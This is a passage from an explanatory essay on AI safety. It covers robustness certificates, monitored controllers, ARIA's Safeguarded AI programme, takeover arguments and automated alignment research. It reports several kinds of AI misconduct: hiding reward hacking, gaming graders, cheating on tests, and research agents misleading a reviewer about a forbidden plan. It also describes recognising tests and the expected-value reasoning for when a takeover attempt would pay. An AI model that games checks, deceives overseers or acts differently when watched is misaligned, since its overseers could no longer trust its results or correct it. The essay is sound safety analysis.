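| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

For comparison, the ordinary ImageNet network that Athalye and colleagues used was right 78% of the time. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Each answer also takes many runs of the network.

The certificate establishes only that the answer will not change within the certified distance, so it can apply equally to a classifier's mistake, such as labelling a cat as a dog. Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel can be a large change by this measure of distance, though a person would hardly notice. The CIFAR-10 attack described earlier is also outside the worked example's guarantee, since changing all 3,072 numbers by 8 levels is a distance of 1.74. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise, which give differently shaped guarantees,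 and a series of negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

The RobustBench leaderboard includes one network with a proof for the CIFAR-10 attack itself, obtained by a different method, so the two routes can be compared on exactly the same property:

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Under the best known attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | No proof |
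| Adversarial training, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | No proof |
| Training for verification, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

Known attacks reduce the verified network's accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points of the minimum proven for any attack. But the network misclassifies more than half of the pictures even without an attack. For most uses, the 2024 network is the better choice, even though a new attack could lower its score. The verified network is from 2020 and later certified networks may well do better, so the size of the gap between these two networks is not necessarily general.

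### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call for guarantees for systems that act in the world. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. In principle, someone could also plant a trigger that testers could not find in a network without breaking a cryptographic code.

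Their proposal has three parts:

- **The world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- **The safety specification** defines, in the same mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. Other people can check its work.

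Randomised smoothing fits this pattern. Its world model is an attacker who can change the picture by at most R, its specification is that the classifier's answer stays the same, and its verifier is the calculation from noisy copies.

The controller of a water tank is a simple example of a system that acts. Suppose an AI controller decides each minute how much water to pump into a 1,000-litre tank, from 0 to 50 litres. The world model is that customers use between 10 and 40 litres a minute, so the new level is the old level plus the inflow minus what they use. The specification is that the level always stays between 100 and 900 litres.

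The engineers do not have to prove anything about the AI. They add a monitor that allows an inflow only if the next level would be acceptable for every demand from 10 to 40 litres. If the AI proposes anything else, a simple backup controller takes over, pumping 40 litres when the tank holds less than 500 and 10 litres otherwise. The proof has two cases:

- If the level is between 100 and 500, the backup leaves it the same or raises it by up to 30 litres, so it ends between 100 and 530.
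- If the level is between 500 and 900, the backup leaves it the same or lowers it by up to 30 litres, so it ends between 470 and 900.

A safe action is therefore always available, and if the level is safe in one minute, it will be safe in the next, for as long as the system runs. The AI can be a network of any size and can save money by pumping when electricity is cheap. The guarantee would hold even if the AI recognised tests and behaved differently in use, which is an advantage over an argument from testing. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes this arrangement of a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one that engineers could certify for machinery and infrastructure.

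### The world model is an empirical claim

The most serious objection is that nobody can prove the world model is accurate. If a pipe bursts and 60 litres a minute leave the tank, the proof is still valid but the tank runs dry. A faulty level sensor would have a similar effect. The claim that demand stays between 10 and 40 litres a minute is about customers and pipes, so engineers have to support it with measurements, as they would any other extrapolation.

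One reply is to make the model cautious. The engineers could allow for any demand up to 50 litres, the most the pump can replace. If they allowed for more, no controller could keep the tank safe and the proof would fail, but the failure would show that they need a larger pump. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose using several world models, or a probability distribution over them, when the facts are uncertain.

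Another reply is to check the model while the system runs. Ammann wants monitors that compare new observations with the world model and raise an alarm when the two don't match. In the burst pipe example, a monitor would detect within a minute that water was leaving too fast. If the tank was just under half full and the backup pumped 40 litres a minute, a person would have about 20 minutes to act before the level fell below 100. But if the level was already near the limit, the alarm would come too late.

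These replies make the assumption easier to defend, but the proof still depends on it. Suppose the engineers want to claim that demand leaves the expected range on at most one day in 10,000. By the rule of three, they would need about 30,000 days of records without an exception, or 82 years. The proof moves the problem of rare failures from the AI to its surroundings. That can be a large improvement, because a water company understands pipes much better than anyone understands a neural network, and other tanks can supply more data. This shift helps much less when the surroundings are people who adapt to the AI.

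### Harm is hard to specify

A proof also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out. An AI that switched the pump between 0 and 50 litres every minute could satisfy the monitor and still wear out the pump. The engineers could add a rule about pump wear once they thought of it, but empirical iteration also works by fixing problems as people identify them.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to define formally in general, though they cite theoretical proposals for both. They suggest defining harm for a particular setting where possible, and using several specifications at once so that a gap in one matters less. The specifications can still share a gap, like the separately written programs that failed together. Ammann adds that specifications involve choices about acceptable risk, so the people affected should have a say in those choices. Writing specifications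 is sensible for a tank or a power grid, where engineers already agree on many limits. Nobody has a comparable specification for an assistant that gives advice on medicine, money and family quarrels.

### Proofs and large models

Methods that prove properties of a network directly scale poorly. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, far fewer than modern language models have. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two leading families of methods still apply only to small networks and that most defences of language models lack provable guarantees. However, it predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

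Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that the water tank example requires no proof about the network. This reply is good when the AI produces a number whose consequences engineers can calculate, but weak for a chatbot. A monitor would have to predict what the reader will understand and do before deciding whether a paragraph is safe to send. A developer could restrict the chatbot to approved answers, but most people would prefer a chatbot without that restriction.

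### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to build such systems. Dalrymple launched the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers".

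The programme has since dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025) explained that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to software tools for modelling and proof.

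It also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems such as power grids, though it let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Demonstrating a good gatekeeper does less to reduce the danger if anyone can run a powerful model without one.

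The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises a further call with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. Some of this work bears directly on AI safety, since the projects' targets include software that contains AI agents. But the programme now aims mostly to protect computers from attack, including attack by AI, and less to prove that an AI system will behave well. ARIA dropped the larger demonstrations before anyone had tried them, so the change is not evidence that the original idea fails.

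### Machine-written proofs

Engineers could prove properties of software before AI could help, but only with a great deal of labour. In a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann says the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size, and she expects AI to change that.

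The reason for optimism is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. An AI system can try thousands of approaches, most of them wrong, and nobody has to trust it, because the checker rejects the failures. Ammann cites a 2025 paper in *Nature* on AI that produces checked proofs at the level of the mathematical Olympiad. She also cites Claude Opus 4.6's rewrite of 16,000 lines of biology software, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The first result concerns mathematics and the second concerns writing programs without proofs, so neither shows how much cheaper it has become to verify a large commercial program. ARIA presents practical, large-scale verification as a hypothesis for its projects to test.

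Even a large saving on proofs would not shorten the work of writing specifications. Suppose a project takes 10 days to write the specification and 90 days to prove that the program meets it. If AI makes the proof a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, 92% of which go to the specification. An organisation that then verifies ten times as many programs needs ten times as much careful thought about what those programs should do. Ammann likewise describes trust shifting to the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit especially carefully.

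Mistakes in a specification can be very simple. Someone might specify a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI could prove it in seconds. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple argues that an AI finds it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because the proof has to cover every case. This is true for a given specification, but if the specification is flawed, a useless program can still satisfy it in every case.

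AI can help people find such gaps by suggesting examples that meet the specification but still look wrong. It could also write the first draft of the specification, but someone would have to check that the draft matches what they intended, which a proof checker can't do. A proof about the sandbox in OpenAI's July incident, for instance, would have been valuable only if it had covered every route by which an agent could reach the internet.

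## Systems that cannot be tested safely before use

After the July incident, OpenAI could stop its agents, study the records and change its safeguards. In all the cases so far, people could learn from a failure because they could still respond to it. Some researchers expect future AI systems whose first serious failure nobody could correct. They argue that empirical iteration can't make such systems safe, even if it works well in most other fields.

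### How the cycle can break

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the researcher John Wentworth argues that alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, should concentrate on cases where developers can't see a system's problems and work on them one at a time. He thinks that people will probably survive if developers can do this, and that most of the danger therefore lies in cases where they can't.

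This argument is about priorities and doesn't show that such cases are likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that iteration has a 90% chance of working, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 5.9%, of which 5 percentage points come from the 10% chance that iteration fails.

Wentworth mentions two well-known ways iteration can fail. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first try, or a system might behave well to deceive its developers. But he spends most of the essay on simpler problems, which he considers more robust.

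Training can hide a fault instead of removing it. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors but customers are no better off. He sees the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. A model can earn a good rating by avoiding an error or by making one that raters overlook.

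Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and raters notice 80 of them. Training removes 60 of those 80 and turns the other 20 into errors that look right. The model has improved from 100 errors to 40, but raters notice none of those that remain. Unnoticed errors have doubled from 20 to 40, and more of the same feedback can't reduce them.

Experiments can test how often training hides a problem instead of fixing it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites one in which researchers trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's reward hacking without removing it. However, Carlsmith doesn't think iteration always hides problems. Training a model against a detector creates far more pressure to evade it than using the detector only to check the finished model.

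Developers may also not know what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it and shares the plans. The generator works, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. A real case is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test of the fuel would not have revealed the harm, which came from decades of widespread use.

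An AI could suggest the right questions, but people might be unable to check its answers. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy mix gunpowder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it gives visions of distant places, the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. He could test the recipe himself, but only by mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

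The last problem is that some goals are hard to measure. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who contrasts persuading a voter to support a candidate with helping the voter work out whom to support. A campaign can try many messages and measure which ones persuade people. Nobody can measure in the same way whether a voter has chosen wisely, so trial and error tends to improve the persuasion.

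Companies have long hidden problems from themselves, and Wentworth argues that humanity has survived this because wiping out the species is hard with only twentieth-century human abilities. Much of his argument therefore depends on whether AI makes such mistakes much more destructive, because people could eventually correct the leaded petrol mistake.

### Before and After

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, centres on the difference between two periods in the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in intellectual ability. In the period they call Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the period they call After, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried, so developers have to align the system Before in a way that ensures it never tries After.

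*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, compares this to making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still throw him out. His good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

A developer could test an AI by trying to fool it into thinking it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI weak enough to be fooled. An AI that has built its own escape route and understands it in detail is in a different position from one that has only been told a route exists. They object similarly to having several superintelligences police one another, because this would also have to work the first time it mattered.

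They illustrate the danger with Newton's physics, which made excellent predictions for centuries. Newton's formula for momentum is mass times speed. Einstein's formula multiplies that by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. For a space probe travelling at 17 kilometres a second, the correction is less than two parts in a billion. At half the speed of light, it is 15%. Decades of successful flights would have given engineers very strong evidence for a formula that would fail on an interstellar mission, and their only warnings would have been small anomalies such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

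Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should not advance AI as far as they can. They have a good example from physics of a regularity that fails to hold outside the tested range, but the example can't show that alignment will fail too.

### Which premises evidence can test

The argument combines several premises, and evidence can tell us much more about some than others:

| Premise | Evidence that could bear on it |
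|---|---|
| AI will become able to overpower people | Tests of separate skills, such as hacking, though success at each would not prove that a takeover would work |
| No safe test can reproduce that situation | Little needed, since a test that gave an AI this power would not be safe |
| Good conduct without that power may not carry over | Experiments that vary a weaker model's power and its chance of getting caught |
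| Nobody could correct the failure | Exercises and tests of defences, but never a full trial |
| No existing theory can bridge the gap | How well current theories predict the conduct of new models |

According to Lawfare's review, the book's central thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

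The third premise in the table most needs support. Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test a real opportunity for takeover, but points out that people often predict behavior in situations they haven't observed. For example, he can be confident that a man he knows wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed the man one. A critic has to explain why the new situation differs in a way that matters, as Steel required of anyone extrapolating from rats to humans.

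Carlsmith's example is easier than the AI case. People have known many others who had access to knives and can learn from them which kinds of people are dangerous, whereas nobody has met an AI with the power to overthrow a government. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with bad aims would gain much more by acting on them once it could win than before. This seems a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that an AI would have such aims.

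### Whether weaker systems would give warning

The most direct reply to the claim that people will get only one chance is that AI progress is gradual. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticises the book for treating AI as either safely weak or fatally strong. It predicts that different skills will pass human level at different times, while people use AI to improve their own defences. It illustrates this with Bob, who stands for AI and starts as an intern, then becomes a manager and later the mayor of a real town. To surprise everyone at the end, each version of Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. In the paper's view, people are more likely to have many chances and miss them all than to have only one.

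The 2026 incidents support this in part. Agents visibly misbehaved long before any could threaten humanity. But OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, so a gradual series of failures helps only developers who recognise them.

A commenter on the post replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between failures people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observer. However many small steps developers take, they still have to rely on lessons from the first kind of failure to avoid the second. Another commenter on *A non-review* was less convinced that the gap matters, because a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

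How much warning people get would depend partly on when the AI calculates that a takeover attempt is worthwhile. Suppose a system would gain ten times as much from a successful takeover as it would lose by getting caught. An attempt then has a positive expected value at any chance of success above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A system that acted as soon as it passed that point would fail about nine times in ten, which would give people a very clear warning. A system that expected its chances to improve would do better to wait.

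One commenter described a case in which waiting would be especially dangerous. Suppose, on an invented scale, that AI systems can reliably hide bad aims from level 5 and can take over from level 9. Developers can catch and study deceptive systems only up to level 4, but their methods must work at level 9. The systems they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that hide badly. Better monitoring could raise the level at which hiding becomes reliable, so iteration can still help even on this pessimistic account.

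The two sides also discussed what evidence might change a sceptic's mind. One commenter asked for either failure rates close to zero on existing safety tests or a complete explanation of GPT-2 Small, a very simple model by current standards. Either would have changed that commenter's expectations, though probably not their overall view. Another commenter warned against trying to drive failure rates to zero, because researchers with that goal tend to count every fall in the rate as progress, the same mistake Wentworth's executive made with the dashboard.

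### Letting each model align the next

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that people may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need to build AI researchers they can trust with a demanding project, and those researchers can then align a slightly more capable generation, which aligns the next.

In the post's example, developers train an agent to do machine-learning research that would take a human expert 12 months, which is short enough for the developers to check the work. They then ask it to build an agent that can be trusted with 24-month projects. The weaker agent might supervise the stronger one by dividing the checking among many copies of itself. It could also test the new agent on problems whose answers it has but the new agent lacks, such as predicting events that have already happened.

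Ten thousand copies of such a researcher, running at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. But they would complete only ten years' worth of steps that have to happen one after another, and the post acknowledges that this may matter.

The proposal depends on whether small faults shrink or grow from one generation of models to the next. Suppose each generation's tendency to disobey instructions is k times that of the previous one. After 20 generations, the tendency falls to about 12% of its original level if k is 0.9, and grows almost sevenfold if k is 1.1. The hope in the post is that partial obedience leads to better obedience, which means k is less than 1. Developers can check whether faults shrink between today's models, but only for faults they can detect.

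Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book, in a passage the post quotes in a footnote, that an AI would have to exceed humanity's geniuses to solve alignment, and that nobody should trust such an AI before alignment is solved. The post disagrees, arguing that trustworthy agents that can do year-long projects might be enough. It says these agents would face tasks very similar to those they were trained on, and would not suddenly be in charge of an army.

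Critics in the comments objected that the plan's first step already assumes a solution. One noted that Claude still cheats on hour-long programming tasks, even though a program can at least check those for changes to the tests. Another recalled an early RLHF experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball because human graders couldn't tell that it wasn't. An AI doing alignment research might similarly learn to write arguments that only look right. This objection is serious because the people judging the first generation's alignment research would often be judging arguments.

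### Theory has to cross the same gap

Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers who have to succeed on the first try need strong predictive theories. But theorists, like experimenters, have no superintelligence to observe, so they can't check their assumptions against one. Even an excellent theory, such as Newton's physics, can fail outside the conditions in which it was tested. Any technical plan, whether it relies on experiments, proofs or interpretability, would therefore end with a step that nobody has tried.

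Theory can make it safer to extend a method from weaker systems to ones that cannot be tested safely before use. A theorist who knows why the method works may be able to say which changes would break it, as physicists can now say at what speeds Newton's formula is accurate enough. But the theory itself needs evidence before anyone relies on it, and most of that evidence has to come from weaker systems.

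A more practical response is to make the steps between systems smaller. Wentworth distinguishes worlds where iteration works from worlds where it fails, but which world developers are in depends partly on what they do. They can look for methods that are more likely to work on stronger systems, or narrow the gap between the systems they test and the stronger ones. For example, they might build a system that exceeds people in one important skill and study it where the worst it could do would be survivable. Carlsmith expects even a superintelligence to be easier to contain if developers only examine its internals and never put it to work.

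Small steps take time, and a company that stops to study each model may fall behind one that doesn't. Competition between companies and countries would probably have to ease before developers could work this way. Even then, some uncertainty would remain at each step.

### When a model recognises the test

All these proposals need tests that show how a system would behave in use. Bengio and colleagues reported that models are getting better at recognising tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model with this ability won't necessarily behave differently when tested, but if it does, good test results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in use.

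Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share r of n tests, only (1 − r)n of them can reveal a fault. When none does, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate in use of about 3/((1 − r)n). For 3,000 clean tests, the bounds are:

| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests | Upper bound on failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
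| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

The developer can't work out r from the clean record, because a harmless model and a model that recognises every test would produce the same results. Asking the model whether it thinks it is in a test helps only if it answers honestly. More tests of the same kind help little when r is close to 1, which strengthens the case for realistic tasks and gradual release, as in the payments example.

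A lower failure rate after training is similarly ambiguous, because the model may have become safer or may have become better at recognising tests. Developers who use automatic scores to choose between hundreds of training methods should therefore also measure evaluation awareness.

### Automated alignment researchers

The strongest recent evidence for iteration comes from an experiment in which methods were chosen this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misconduct in small open models. They did most of their work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

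Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. If an automatic monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's work. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' own questions.

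For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. For each problem, the team took the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is only 43%. The team also rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, although small losses could pass this check.

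These were the best results:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it has internally marked as false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
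| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

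The improvements carried over to a further benchmark that the team had hidden from the agents, where the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. The team also ran Petri, an automated audit that uses multi-turn conversations designed to provoke misconduct, and the chosen methods did better than the original models in almost every comparison. The team had not used the audit to choose the methods, so it was a separate test, but no outside organisation ran it.

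The methods also worked on larger models, which had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters as the originals across the ten failures, and 4.5 times as many for deception. This is good evidence that the methods' success was not specific to one small network. However, the team trained each larger model with the method, so the result shows that the method transfers, but not that good behaviour in a small model predicts good behaviour in a large one. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise.

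For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. A team of five agents cost roughly $130 for that time, at about $4 an hour per agent and not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

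The contest was unequal because the people had one attempt and never saw a score. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents' result was the best of about 150. If the quality of ideas followed a bell curve and both groups were equally good, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about 1.0 above. The agents could therefore win just by making more attempts. That is still an advantage for a developer who wants the problem fixed, and it comes from iterating quickly.

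In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This looks like a first step towards one model aligning the next, but the agent was optimising for this audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The team rejected methods that raised evaluation awareness, as it had in its experiments with larger open models.

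### Failures without a benchmark

Chen and colleagues chose problems that people had already named and learned to measure. They acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Emergent misalignment had no benchmark before researchers found it by accident. The training runs were also short, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that appear only after days of work. The team did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

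Monitoring also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the team reported came from cheating, but the team says that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitoring may miss agents that cheat more carefully.

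The experiment weakens the broad claim that training against tests only hides problems, because these models improved on tests that the training had not targeted. It does not refute the narrower arguments of Wentworth or of Yudkowsky and Soares, because it dealt with visible faults in models that could not do serious harm.

### Research that only argument can check

To tell which alignment research AI could safely take over, Carlsmith sorts it by how people can evaluate it. "Number-go-up" work has a clear score, such as training loss or the share of jailbreaks that succeed. "Normal science" has experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics, but people still have to judge whether a result is interesting and what it means. "Conceptual research" has none of these checks available when people need to rely on it, so they can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it.

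Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how it can be checked, not on how original it is. He doesn't count Einstein's relativity, though it was a huge conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions. An argument that a new kind of AI won't seek power once it controls an army would count, even if it were quite simple.

The automated researchers did "number-go-up" work, in which progress means improving a measurable score. Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about automating normal science, since people have a good record of judging it and researchers can run experiments on AI models quickly. He is more worried about conceptual research, because experts in areas such as philosophy and futurism often disagree for a very long time. A company could not simply reward an AI for winning its experts' approval, because the AI might learn to persuade them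 instead of doing good research.

He proposes automating the testable work first and using it to improve methods for judging the rest. For example, researchers could have two AI systems debate questions with known answers and measure how often the judge is right. They could run thousands of these experiments before using debate on a question whose answer nobody knows. Applying debate to that question would still be an extrapolation, but the experiments would give some evidence about when the extrapolation fails.

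Carlsmith takes the intermediate goal from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who proposed a "minimum viable product" for alignment in 2022. Carlsmith's version is AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Leike's idea makes the task look more manageable, because people would have to align only the AIs that do this research and could then work on superintelligence with their help. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, also supports this kind of approach but has emphasized how large the remaining challenge is. Leike and Hubinger can agree on the next experiments and still disagree about how much difficulty will remain afterward.

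Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more doubtful about handing the work to AI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if none of them meant any harm, because many of the tasks are hard to supervise. Writing a safety case is one such task. Carlsmith agrees that it is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into a judgement about risk. In the payments example, an AI could run the 6,000 tests and mark the transcripts, and people could check a sample of its work. If it also wrote the argument that the tests resemble real use, the company would have to judge that argument before real use could prove it wrong.
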